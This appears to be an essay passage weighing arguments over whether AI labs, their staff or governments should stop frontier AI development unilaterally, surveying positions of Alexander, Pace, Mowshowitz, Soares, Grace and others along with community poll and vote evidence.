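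In Alexander's examples, nothing terrible follows if the better side wins, as Ukraine can win its war without destroying the world. In Pace's social network example, the better side is building the same lethal thing as its rival and hopes to fix it afterwards. Which example fits AI depends mainly on whether a careful lab's superintelligence would be much safer than a careless lab's, so disagreement over the analogies is partly disagreement about *C*.

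Pace's examples have a different flaw. His Mexican government has already defeated the cartels when it must decide what to do about the citizens, whereas Plan C is for a world in which nobody can stop the worst companies. His last example does fit the decision facing people at the labs. A company that worked on AI safety is now turning to building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its rival's and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

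Mowshowitz's moral objection puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on, though he accepts that ethical people can disagree with him. Suppose alignment is moderately hard and stopping would raise the chance of Plan A by 8 points. Humanity's chance of survival is then 54% if the lab carries on and about 53% if it stops. Someone who only compares the odds should carry on, but someone who needs a very good reason to take part would probably stop, especially as the numbers are guesses and a company always has an interest in overestimating the benefit of carrying on.

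The moral objection applies with different force to the three duties. It is strongest against companies and researchers who make models more capable, since they are plainly building the dangerous thing. It applies less clearly to alignment researchers and security engineers. Joe Rogero argues that most safety work helps the company build its next model, partly to show that they are building the dangerous thing too. The objection applies least to governments. A country that bans AI is stopping its own companies rather than refusing to join them, so the case for banning it alone depends almost entirely on whether the country's people would be safer.

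Nate Soares demands that Anthropic work to change the conditions that seem to require it to race. This suggests a possible compromise in which a careful lab may take part in the race only if it does everything it can to end the need to do so. Alexander could accept most of that, since he wants a global pause first. Anthropic would find the condition hard to meet because its chief executive opposes a pause.

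### How many people want a lab to stop alone?

Most of the available evidence is against Alexander's reported belief that SURA is now the consensus in rationalist and EA circles.

Opposition to the labs is strong on LessWrong, yet *Against SURA* scored 515 there, compared with 438 for Irving's reply and 289 for Mowshowitz's. People also upvote posts they find valuable but disagree with, so the scores don't show that Alexander won the argument. Still, a community with a settled view would be unlikely to give the highest of the three scores to the post attacking that view.

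The duty to quit has even less visible support. In the small forum polls of 2025, voters on both sites generally thought safety jobs at labs were acceptable, and 80,000 Hours still advertises them. The polls predate the hacks and resignations of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

Katja Grace wants dangerous AI stopped soon, but in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) she reports disagreement among the people she meets. This is useful evidence because she would presumably notice if nearly everyone around her agreed. They worry about regulating too much or in the wrong way, about a stop that might last almost forever, and about involving an unpredictable public. She compares people who fear never restarting to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

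Others have moved towards a middle position. Herd and cousin_it exchanged private drafts on whether to put money and effort into aligning AI or slowing it down, and each persuaded the other on many points (*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, 2026). They say both causes already receive substantial money and effort. Mowshowitz denies that people agree on working exclusively for Plan A.

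Still, Alexander has noticed a real change. *What just happened?*, a LessWrong essay, describes how reluctant the AI safety community was to criticise the companies until recently. It finds only a handful of discussions that challenged them before ChatGPT, and cites the comments on Ben Hoffman's 2017 attack on the OpenAI grant as a sign of how strong the resistance was. Anyone who remembers those years could easily mistake the present criticism for a consensus. Pace, who strongly disagrees with Alexander, also describes him as facing a lot of criticism from people he respects.

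Much of that criticism, however, comes from people who reject the strict version of SURA. Irving would let a lab resume, Lifland would let a country resume, and Mowshowitz thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears. MIRI's main demand is an international halt, which is Plan A. Bengio's appeal to researchers comes close to the second duty, but he offered them safety work elsewhere and has asked the UN for international action. Alexander's definition covers only people who believe stopping is the only ethical course whatever anyone else does, and few of his best-known critics have gone that far.
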